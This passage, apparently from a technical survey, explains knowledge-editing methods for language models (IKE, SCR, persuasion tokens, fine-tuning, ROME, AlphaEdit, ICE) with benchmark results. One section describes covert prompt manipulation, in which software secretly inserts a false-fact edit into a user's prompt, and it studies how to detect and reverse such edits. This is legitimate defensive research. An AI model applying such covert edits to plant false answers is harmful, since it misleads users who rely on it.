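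The drop to 45.0% with random demonstrations shows that retain examples help much less when they are about unrelated subjects. One reason may be that the similar ones sometimes contain the test answer. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer print a complete IKE prompt for an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. Two of its retain demonstrations state that the native language of Montesquieu is French. "The native language of Montesquieu is" is also one of CounterFact's neighborhood prompts for Darrieux, so the model could copy that answer from its own prompt. If this happens often, the 77.0% overstates how well IKE protects facts that its demonstrations don't mention.

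The demonstrations also match the test questions in format. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the one-line facts with longer passages adapted from Wikipedia in 100 cases, IKE scored 75% on the edited prompts and 73% on the neighborhood prompts. The passages without demonstrations scored 65% and 64%. IKE still helped, but much less than with one-line facts.

Larger models did better with IKE, at least among those available in 2023:

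| Model | Weights | Paraphrase score (%) | Neighborhood score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 85.1 | 72.0 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 96.3 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 97.5 | 79.8 |
| OPT | 175 billion | 98.8 | 85.1 |

GPT-2 XL could fit only 16 demonstrations in its prompt, which probably explains part of its low scores. Size alone didn't solve the neighborhood problem, since OPT scored only 32.3% when given the new fact without demonstrations. Size has since become a poor predictor of scores. In the 2026 tests, Llama 3 8B reached 99.3% and 84.4% with IKE, about the same as a 2022 model more than twenty times larger.

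### The test hands over the right edit

In all of these tests, the prompt includes the relevant edit. When GPT-J gets a paraphrase about the UK prime minister, the prompt already contains the UK edit and 32 demonstrations selected for it, so nothing has to search a memory. SERAC's score on paraphrases includes its classifier's mistakes, but IKE's score includes no errors from finding the edit, because the tests always supply the right one.

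The same assumption may make IKE's neighborhood score lower than it would be in use. A good search step would not retrieve the UK edit for a question about India's prime minister, so the base model's answer would stay the same, but the test always includes the edit in the prompt. IKE's published scores therefore measure how well a model uses an edit it has been given. They don't measure how well a system finds the relevant edit, which a memory-based method also has to do.

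Zheng and colleagues recognized that a growing list of edits wouldn't fit in the prompt. They suggested storing the edits in an external memory, retrieving the one relevant to each question, and giving the base model the question without an edit when none is relevant.

### SCR: retrieve, check, then answer

Selective contextual reasoning (SCR), from He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, works much like that suggestion, but without demonstrations. Its memory is a list of facts in plain text. When a question arrives:

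1. A retriever, a separate network trained for text search, compares the question with every stored fact and returns the few most similar ones.
2. The language model reads the question and these candidates and picks the fact that matches what the question asks. If none does, it returns "no relevant fact".
3. If the model picked a fact, it gets that fact and the question together, with an instruction to answer from the updated fact. Otherwise it gets only the question.

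The second step does the same job as SERAC's scope classifier, but it uses an ordinary instruction to the base model instead of a trained network. He et al. added it because similarity scores alone couldn't filter out questions about other facts involving the edited subject, such as "What is the capital of the UK?" after an edit about its prime minister. SERAC's classifier also had trouble with such questions.

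Because the model passes on only one fact, SCR, like SERAC, can't combine two edits to answer one question. The second step also instructs the model to reject the candidates if they can't answer the question. Read literally, that rules out the UK edit for "How old is the UK prime minister?", because the edit doesn't contain Johnson's age. This wording works against portability, though a capable model will probably interpret it more loosely.

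Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that SCR beat every weight-changing method they tested, though it answered more slowly. Their team includes all three of SCR's inventors.

### Replacing the demonstrations with trained tokens

IKE's demonstrations make the prompt long. Youssef and colleagues measured an average of 959 tokens per edit for Qwen2.5-7B. They replaced the demonstrations with "persuasion tokens", trained vectors placed directly before and after the new fact. These vectors don't correspond to words, but the model receives them as input in the same way as the vectors for ordinary tokens. The model's weights stay frozen.

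Training makes the short prompt produce the same predictions as the long one. With $P_{PT}$ for the model's next-token probabilities after the short prompt and $P_{IKE}$ for those after the full IKE prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big[P_{PT} \,\|\, P_{IKE}\big]$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For neighboring questions, the target is the unedited model's prediction instead of IKE's. That gives the tokens a chance to do better than the method they imitate, and on CounterFact they did:

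| Model | Neighborhood score, unedited (%) | New fact only (%) | IKE (%) | Persuasion tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 82.7 | 53.4 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5 | 36.7 | 73.8 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.4 | 49.4 | 84.4 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.8 | 38.6 | 81.7 | 85.8 |

Persuasion tokens scored 98.4% or higher on paraphrases, slightly above IKE on every model. Youssef and colleagues tried five numbers of tokens and reported the best result, which slightly inflates the method's scores.

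The average prompt shrank to 58 tokens, and the time per answer fell from 0.17 to 0.03 seconds. Training took about 15 and a half hours, so the researchers calculated that the tokens save computing time only after 398,000 answers. Training also requires access to the model's internals, whereas IKE works with any model that accepts a long prompt, including one available only as an online service.

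Youssef and colleagues also tested prompts with other edits placed between the relevant edit and the question. With 100 other edits, all four models still scored at least 98.8% on paraphrases, so they could still use the right one. The neighborhood score held up on GPT-J but fell from 90.2% to 74.8% on Llama 3 and from 86.2% to 72.8% on Qwen2.5-14B, so these two models became worse at ignoring the edit when the question was about something else. This suggests that filtering edits before they reach the prompt, as SCR does, would still be useful even if every edit fitted in the prompt.

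### Learning which demonstrations to choose

IKE always uses the same mix of demonstrations. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced DR-IKE, which trains a small network to rank the retain demonstrations and drop the less useful ones. It trains the network with reinforcement learning, which tries out choices and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

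Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that DR-IKE's reward counted only whether the edit succeeded. Retain demonstrations can interfere with an edit, so the network learned to discard them. On the small model Llama-3.2-3B, DR-IKE raised edit success from IKE's 78.0% to 85.0%, but the neighborhood score fell from 52.0% to 34.7%.

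Their own method, MO-IKE, builds the prompt one step at a time. At each step, the network adds a copy, update or retain demonstration or decides to stop. The base model then answers three questions with the finished prompt, and the reward is

$$r = \mathbb{1}\{\text{edit correct}\} - \lambda_1\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{paraphrase wrong}\} - \lambda_2\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{neighbor wrong}\}$$

with fixed weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. For each edit, MO-IKE tries several prompts and reinforces the choices in those that score above the group's average.

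On Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over five training runs, MO-IKE raised edit success from DR-IKE's 87.1% to 91.1% and the neighborhood score from 41.0% to 63.4%, while the paraphrase score fell from 79.1% to 77.7%. The wider choice of demonstrations seems to account for more of the neighborhood gain than the penalties in the reward. In a separate comparison, MO-IKE without penalties had a neighborhood score of 50.0%, against 34.7% for DR-IKE, and adding both penalties raised it to 57.7%.

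A network trained with Llama-3.2-3B also worked about equally well for Mistral-7B without retraining, so it had probably learned something about useful demonstrations that isn't specific to one model.

These percentages aren't comparable with those from the other IKE experiments. Wang and colleagues report an edit success of only 58.0% for IKE on Mistral-7B, while Zheng and colleagues and Youssef and colleagues both found 100% on the models they tested. Wang and colleagues define edit success as the share of cases in which the new answer is more probable than the old one, but they also report that the new answer led by 84.5 percentage points on average. An average lead can't exceed the share of cases with a lead, so they must have calculated at least one of these figures in a way that doesn't match its description. The ranking of the methods may still hold, since all of them went through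 the same test.

### Detecting and reversing an edit in the prompt

Anyone who can add text to a prompt can make an IKE edit, including someone who wants the model to give false answers. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) considered a user whose question passes through another company's software, which secretly inserts an edit. They asked whether the user could detect the edit and get the original answer back.

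To detect edits, they trained a simple classifier on the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next tokens. It reached F1 scores (which combine missed edits and false alarms) of 86.5% on GPT-2 XL, 82.8% on GPT-J and 83.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. However, the unedited examples were all short prompts with nothing before the question. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognize any long, informative prompt, and it could raise false alarms when a user supplies an ordinary document.

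To reverse edits, the researchers trained reversal tokens, which are similar to persuasion tokens. They go between the edit and the question, and are trained to move the model's predictions back toward those it makes without the edit. On Llama 3.1 8B, only 0.6% of answers matched the unedited model's while the edit was in place, compared with about 84% when reversal tokens were added. The average with reversal tokens was 81% on GPT-J and 67% on GPT-2 XL, where results varied a lot between training runs. As a side effect, the tokens changed between 9% and 16% of answers when the prompt contained no edit.

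On the two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an ordinary token sometimes worked almost as well. Inserting their beginning-of-text marker before the question restored 76% and 61% of the original answers, respectively. The marker probably signals that what came before it belongs to a different text. Inserting the marker didn't help on Llama 3.1.

An IKE edit can be reversed because it changes only the prompt and leaves the old fact in the weights. In more than 60% of cases, the token GPT-J ranked first before the edit was still among its ten most likely tokens afterward. The model may therefore still give the old answer in any response, despite the edit.

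### When the model keeps its old answer

Estimates of how often models keep to their stored answer differ widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, in which models kept to their stored answer 47% of the time, with a 2024 experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which they followed the supplied text 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the supplied text. The 2021 experiment swapped a name in an existing passage, while the 2024 experiment used fluent passages written to support the new answer.

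In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested a close variant of plain fact prompting on 31 models with up to 32 billion weights. They put a false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" before a question about Poland's capital. On average, the models gave the stored answer for 30% of capitals and 58% of official languages, but for only 7% of company founders. Some of the small models had never learned the founders, so they had no stored answer to give. Larger models generally kept to their stored answers more often. This is consistent with IKE's better results on larger models, because IKE's prompts included demonstrations of when to follow the new fact.

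The results for capitals make GPT-J's 99.7% on CounterFact look less impressive. CounterFact's scoring is lenient, and many of its edits are about people and places that rarely appear in a model's training data, so the prompt has less stored knowledge to override.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt could reverse the outcome. Rewording the question changed how often a model gave the stored answer by as much as 95 percentage points. Inserting 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The same kind of filler had the opposite effect on several newer models. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made Qwen3 models rely less on stored answers and the Ministral Instruct models rely on them more. A score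 from one model and one question format is therefore weak evidence of how an edit will do elsewhere.

Replacing the bare sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the same claim raised the probability of the new answer on all 31 models, typically by 19 percentage points. Corrections stored as text would probably work better as short explanatory paragraphs than as single lines.

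More recent commercial models also follow text that looks credible. *Three Regimes* cites a 2025 experiment by Sun and colleagues in which plausible but false text cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on questions it should have answered from memory. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, realistic documents that contradicted answers the models had reliably gotten right. The models usually adopted the document's answer, although the GPT and Claude models kept their own more often than the others did. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict, and those were much more likely to give the stored answer.

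The models resisted most on FaithEval, a dataset whose false claims are obvious. The edits in CounterFact, a dataset used to test editing, are also false, and some are absurd. A current model that rejects such an edit might accept a true and plausible correction, so these tests could underestimate how well prompting works for real updates.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), however, reports that text in the prompt was least likely to change a model's answers about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than how well known it was. Facts that change over time are the ones that most often need editing, but the disputed facts may explain part of the result, since a single piece of text is weaker evidence about a disputed fact than about a country's new prime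 minister.

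## Optimizing the weights for one fact: fine-tuning and ROME

Fine-tuning continues a model's ordinary training, but on the corrected answer. For an edit $(x_e, y_e)$, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y_e \mid x_e)$$

If the model gives "Boris Johnson" a probability of 1% after "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", the loss is 4.6. At 97% it is 0.03. Training repeats three steps:

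1. Compute the loss with the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{FT}$, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss.
3. Move the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{FT}$, where $\eta$ sets the step size.

Researchers stop the optimization at different points. In the MEND paper, Mitchell and colleagues stopped when the new answer became the model's most likely one, or after 100 steps. Meng and colleagues continued until the loss reached 0.03, which makes the new answer more probable but changes the weights more.

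### What the loss leaves out

A loss near zero guarantees reliability, because the model then almost always gives the new answer to the edited question. But the loss doesn't measure answers to any other question. It can be zero whether the model says "Boris Johnson" only in response to that exact wording or in response to any question about a prime minister.

Both failures appear in Meng and colleagues' single-editing results on CounterFact:

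| Model | Method | Edited prompts (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Neighborhood score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning with a weight limit | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning with a weight limit | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
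| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Plain fine-tuning on GPT-J spread the new answer to about 90% of the neighborhood prompts. It could also damage the model's writing. After an edit that made the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, GPT-J wrote that his parents were from "Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt". Limiting how much the weights could change protected the neighborhood prompts, but the edit failed on about half of the paraphrases.

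### Restricting the change

The weight limit comes from Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*. Ideally, they wrote, training would lower the loss on the new facts while keeping the loss on all other facts from rising by more than a small amount. Checking every other fact at every step is too expensive, so they limited the distance the weights could move:

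$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert_\infty \le \delta$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, and the condition prevents any single weight from changing by more than $\delta$. After each step, the method resets any weight beyond this limit to the nearest allowed value.

Zhu and colleagues edited 32 facts at once in BERT-Base, an early Google language model, by training only its last layer. With no limit on how far the weights could move, the model got 82.5% of the edited facts right, but its accuracy on unedited facts fell from 50.5% to 1.1%. With a limit, it got 77.8% of the edited facts and 43.4% of the unedited ones right. Also mixing unedited facts into the training data raised accuracy on unedited facts to 46.5% but lowered it on edited facts to 74.3%.

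If the limit $\delta$ is too small, the model can't learn the edit, and if $\delta$ is too large, the limit has no effect. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the editing method MEMIT, used a softer penalty on the weights for 10,000 edits and found the same trade-off between generality and specificity. The size of the weight change is also an imperfect measure of damage, because a small change can alter many answers.

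A KL penalty measures the change in the answers themselves. It adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(y_e \mid x_e) + \mathrm{KL}\big[p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{loc}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big]$$

The second term grows when the model's predictions for an unrelated input $x_{loc}$ move away from the original ones. Someone has to supply those inputs for every edit. Mitchell and colleagues gave this version access to the training set at the time of editing and called it an "oracle", since an ordinary user might not have that data. Their results on large models were:

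| Model | Weights | Edit success, fine-tuning | Edit success, with KL | Drawdown, fine-tuning | Drawdown, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.195 | 0.026 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | 0.58 | 0.55 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 0.87 | 0.85 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

On GPT-J, the penalty cut edit success by more than half and barely reduced the damage. On GPT-Neo, it removed most of the damage and lowered edit success less. Edit success averages the results on the edited prompt and a variant of it, so a score of 0.36 means that at most 72% of the edits worked even on the edited prompt itself. The penalty apparently kept many edits from succeeding within 100 steps.

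The two halves of the table use different tasks. The T5 models answered zsRE questions. The GPT models had to continue a Wikipedia passage with ten specified tokens, and the "paraphrase" was the same passage with its beginning cut off. The T5 drawdown is low partly because the test questions were random, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an edit may also have given these models useful practice at answering questions. Fine-tuning was more successful on BART-base, a much smaller model, where it reached an edit success of 0.96 on zsRE.

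Another restriction is to train only one layer. Zhu and colleagues found that this worked better than training all of BERT, and that the first or last layer was usually the best choice. Meng and colleagues trained one matrix in one layer, which they picked after a search on 50 CounterFact records. The fine-tuning scores in their table therefore already reflect this restriction, which wasn't enough to protect neighboring facts.

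### Adding more sentences to the training text

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, changed the training data instead of restricting the weights. They trained on the edit $\mathcal{E}$, a set of paraphrases $\mathcal{P}$ and a set of facts that should stay the same, $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\min_\theta\ -\sum_{(x, y) \in \mathcal{E} \cup \mathcal{P} \cup \mathcal{R}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

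The "paraphrases" are the original sentence preceded by random words from the unedited model, such as "The present invention relates. The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". For a single edit, $\mathcal{R}$ contains the 15 most similar facts in the edit training set, excluding any fact used in the test. Retain demonstrations serve a similar purpose in an IKE prompt.

On GPT-2 XL with single edits, the scores were:

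| Method | zsRE paraphrases (%) | CounterFact paraphrases (%) | CounterFact neighborhood score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.1 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with added sentences | 99.9 | 87.3 | 69.0 |
| ROME | 88.1 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

All three methods got at least 98.6% of the edited prompts right. With the added sentences, fine-tuning scored higher than ROME on zsRE and closed most of the gap in neighborhood score on CounterFact. Each edit took about 1.4 seconds.

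Gangadhar and Stratos tested fine-tuning with 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J. They first trained the model to predict only the answer, rather than both the prompt and the answer, which changed little on CounterFact. Adding paraphrases to the training data then mainly improved the paraphrase score, from 62.1% to 92.5%, and adding unedited facts mainly improved the neighborhood score, from 38.0% to 72.0%.

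In this test, the model's fluency score, which falls when text becomes repetitive, dropped from 622 before the edit to 352 after it. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text during the edit brought the score back to 609 but slightly lowered the editing scores.

### Was the baseline set up badly?

Papers that propose new methods often include a version of fine-tuning called FT-L, which limits how much the weights can change. Its loss also differs from the formula at the start of this section. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) describes FT-L as training every answer token from a single prediction at the last token. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as training on only the last token of the answer. Either way, FT-L doesn't properly teach the model an answer of several tokens. A newer version, FT-M, trains on the whole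 answer, one token after another.

The difference is large even for single edits. *In-Context Editing* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on Llama-2-7b-chat with zsRE. The model answered 43.6% of the edited questions correctly after FT-L and 100% after FT-M. The weight limit may explain part of this gap, but a comparison with FT-L clearly understates what fine-tuning can do.

Yang and colleagues found another problem in tests with many edits. Editing studies usually train on one edit until the model has learned it and then move on to the next, so later edits overwrite earlier ones. Going through the whole set repeatedly, as ordinary training does, raised FT-M's reliability from 75.3% to 99.7% and its generality from 67.2% to 91.8% for 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B. Training on several edits per step also did less damage to the model's general abilities.

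They then tried training 160 different parts of LLaMA-3-8B, with five choices of component in each of 32 layers. Nearly all gave almost perfect reliability, but generality and the model's general abilities varied a lot. Their final method, LocFT-BF, trains a different part of each model: one feed-forward matrix in layer 22 of LLaMA-3-8B, one in layer 6 of Qwen2.5-7B, and the whole of layer 23 in Mistral-7B. In free-generation tests with 3,000 edits, LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 33.7 percentage points.

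The order of training can't explain weak results in single editing, because with one edit the two orders are the same. The older objection about paraphrases also still holds. On CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B edited with LocFT-BF got 99.7% of edited prompts right but only 11.8% of paraphrases. Yang and colleagues attribute the low paraphrase score to the irrelevant text at the start of CounterFact's paraphrase prompts, and they improved it by training on prompts with similar text. Gangadhar and Stratos's added sentences also begin with irrelevant text, so part of their gain on CounterFact probably comes from training on the test's format.

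Later papers support both sides. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) tested edits written as longer passages and attributed earlier failures to poor settings. With better settings, fine-tuning beat the specialized methods in all but one comparison. *EtCon* (2025) uses a form of fine-tuning that changes only feed-forward weights as the first stage of a new method. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that constrained fine-tuning still generalizes poorly to other wordings in a newer kind of model, which fills in missing words instead of writing from left to right. It scored 0.99 on CounterFact's edited prompts and 0.28 on other wordings.

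The critics are right that many papers compared their methods with a poor version of fine-tuning. Fixing the loss solves the reliability problem, but good generality still seems to need extra training sentences or a different way of changing the weights.

### ROME: treating a layer as storage

ROME (rank-one model editing) uses gradient descent to find one vector, then calculates the weight change with a formula. It depends on a particular interpretation of a layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token's hidden state separately. A first matrix and a simple nonlinear function turn the hidden state into a vector $k$, and a second matrix $W$ turns $k$ into the output, $v = Wk$.

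Meng and colleagues treat $k$ as a key and $v$ as the value stored under it. When the model reads "Space Needle", for example, the key identifies the subject and the value encodes facts about it, such as its location in Seattle. The matrix $W$ stores all the pairs approximately, so that $WK \approx V$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are their values.

To choose the layer, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a fact it knows:

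1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's tokens, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one saved hidden state back, and check how much of the answer's probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts, noise cut the average probability of the correct answer in GPT-2 XL from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average. Feed-forward outputs in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect at that token. Meng and colleagues therefore edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives layer 6 as the default for GPT-J.

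Tests of the edits fit this choice, since generality in GPT-2 XL also peaked at layer 18. By contrast, after training attention weights in a late layer to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model repeated the new fact but still called the tower a symbol of France. The tracing results are averages, however, and individual facts can differ. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was in the first word, whereas ROME always uses the last token of the subject. Yang and colleagues found that almost any layer can learn an edit, which also suggests that the right layer matters more for generality than for reliability.

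An edit then takes three calculations. To compute **the key** $k_*$, ROME places each of several short random texts before the subject and averages the keys that the subject's last token produces. Without the random texts, ROME's combined score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

**The value** $v_*$ is the output that makes the model give the new answer. ROME finds it in at most 20 steps of gradient descent on a vector $z$, which temporarily replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token:

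$$v_* = \operatorname{argmin}_z\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log p_z(o^* \mid x_j + p)\; +\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid p')\big]$$

The first term is the fine-tuning loss for the prompt $p$, averaged over the random texts $x_j$. The second term uses a prompt $p'$ of the form "Space Needle is a" to keep the edit from changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. This doesn't always work. After an edit naming Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

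**The weight change** stores $v_*$ under $k_*$ while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible. ROME minimizes $\lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert$ subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, which has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}, \qquad C = KK^T$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Nobody has a list of all the model's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys that the model produced from Wikipedia text.

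Any other key $k$ receives a share of the edit equal to

$$\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The factor $C^{-1}$ moves the change into directions that other text rarely uses. In an invented layer with two dimensions, suppose $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so ordinary text uses the first dimension much more, and $k_* = (1, 1)$. A key $(1, 0)$ then receives 10% of the change made at $k_*$, and $(0, 1)$ receives 90%. Without $C^{-1}$, both would receive 50%.

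This also explains ROME's good paraphrase scores. In GPT models, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle can be found in" produce the same key. But "The Space Needle was designed by" also produces that key, so the edit changes the layer's output for every question about the subject. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts always use a different subject, so they can't detect damage to the edited subject's other facts. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when it is asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

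### AlphaEdit: leaving stored keys alone

ROME keeps interference small on average, but it doesn't rule it out for any particular fact. AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, adds that requirement. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of facts to preserve. A weight change $\Delta$ leaves their values alone if $\Delta K_0 = 0$. AlphaEdit multiplies the change by a projection matrix $P$, chosen so that this always holds:

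$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta P K_0 = WK_0$$

To build $P$, Fang and colleagues compute $K_0K_0^T$ from the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts and find its eigenvectors, which are independent directions in the space of keys. If an eigenvector's eigenvalue is zero, none of the preserved keys has a component in that direction. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero form the columns of $\hat{U}$, and the projection $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^T$ removes every part of a change that would act on a preserved key. Exact zeros are rare, so the method treats eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample.

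Fang and colleagues give a formula for many edits. For a first, single edit it simplifies to

$$\Delta P = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(Pk_*)^T}{1 + k_*^T P k_*}$$

This is ROME's formula with $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$ and an extra 1 in the denominator. The 1 comes from a penalty on large changes, and it means the edited key gets only part of the intended change. If $k_*^T P k_*$ is 9, the key gets 90%. If nearly all of the key lies in directions that preserved facts use, the edit will be weak. In the two-dimensional example, ordinary text uses both directions, so $P$ would be zero and AlphaEdit couldn't make the edit. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for edits.

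Storing edits in unused directions may also make them easier to lose. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later fine-tuning removed AlphaEdit's edits more easily than MEMIT's. It suggests that this is because the model's existing knowledge doesn't depend on these directions, so new training can freely overwrite them. AlphaEdit is mainly meant to limit the damage that builds up over many edits.

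### Training the model to imitate its own prompted answers

The fine-tuning loss treats the new answer as the only acceptable output, with a probability of 1 for "Boris Johnson" and 0 for everything else. Qi and colleagues argue that this one-hot target causes overfitting. Their method, in-context editing (ICE), adds a softer target, which is the model's own output when the prompt includes the fact. With $c$ for a short text stating the fact, the loss is

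$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{FT} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x_e) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_e)\big]$$

The second term falls as the model's answer without the text $c$ becomes more like its answer with it. GPT-4 writes $c$. At each step, the model reads $c$, the question and the new answer, and continues writing. Training teaches it to produce the answer and the continuation from the question alone. Because the weights change during training, the model's prompted output changes too, so ICE samples a new target at every step.

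ICE combines the two families of methods. Like IKE, it puts the new fact in the prompt, but only during training, and it stores the finished edit in the weights. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) classifies ICE as context distillation, which trains a model to write the same thing without a text in its prompt as it would with the text. Persuasion tokens are also trained to imitate IKE, but the training changes input vectors instead of the weights.

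Qi and colleagues compared ICE with FT-M and ROME on single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat. Their portability score covers both rewordings and questions that need inference:

| Dataset | Portability: ROME | FT-M | ICE | Locality: ROME | FT-M | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 52.9 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 26.6 | 53.8 | 57.0 |
| Recent Wikidata facts | 36.6 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 46.4 |
| Counterfactual Wikidata facts | 42.5 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 21.1 | 40.8 | 45.9 |

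ICE and FT-M both scored 100% on the edited questions, but ICE scored one or two points higher in portability and three to five points higher in locality. ROME did worse than both in locality, although it had beaten fine-tuning on CounterFact, so its advantage over fine-tuning depends on the model and the test.

The prompted fact seems to help portability. When Qi and colleagues removed it but kept resampling the target, portability fell from 55.5% to 46.0% on zsRE. The case that it helps locality is weaker. They argue that a fact in the prompt should have little effect on unrelated questions, so imitating the prompted model should preserve those answers. But ICE trains only on sampled continuations of the edited question, and facts in a prompt often change the answers to similar questions. In their tests, a version with no prompted fact and a target fixed to the original model had better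 locality than ICE, at 65.6% against 57.0% on zsRE.

ICE's text also scored as more natural under the original model. On zsRE, a ratio based on perplexity was 15.5 for ICE and 27.3 for FT-M (lower is better). But ICE's ratio rose from 15.5 to 281 when $\lambda$ was changed from 1.0 to 0.8, and to 324 when it was changed to 1.2. Such a small change in the loss shouldn't have so large an effect, so the runs at 1.0 may have differed in some other way, and ICE's advantage needs confirmation.

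## Training a second network to change the weights: KE and MEND

Before the first edit, KE (KnowledgeEditor) and MEND (model editor networks with gradient decomposition) each train a second network, called an editor or hypernetwork, that outputs changes to the base model's weights. Most of the computation therefore happens in advance, whereas fine-tuning and ROME work out each edit from scratch.

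The training uses thousands of example edits, each with an unrelated question and usually a paraphrase. For each example, the editor produces a weight change, and the loss measures how the changed model answers both. Training updates only the editor, not the base model. To make a real correction, the editor needs only the question and its answers to produce a weight change, usually in one step. Gangadhar and Stratos add paraphrases and unrelated facts to the training text of every edit, whereas KE and MEND use such examples only while training the editor.

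An earlier method by Sinitsin and colleagues, editable neural networks (ENN), trained the base model itself until ordinary gradient steps produced good edits. This training can change the model's answers before anyone edits it. It also takes so much memory that Mitchell and colleagues couldn't run it on their largest models.

### KE: a gate and an offset for the gradient

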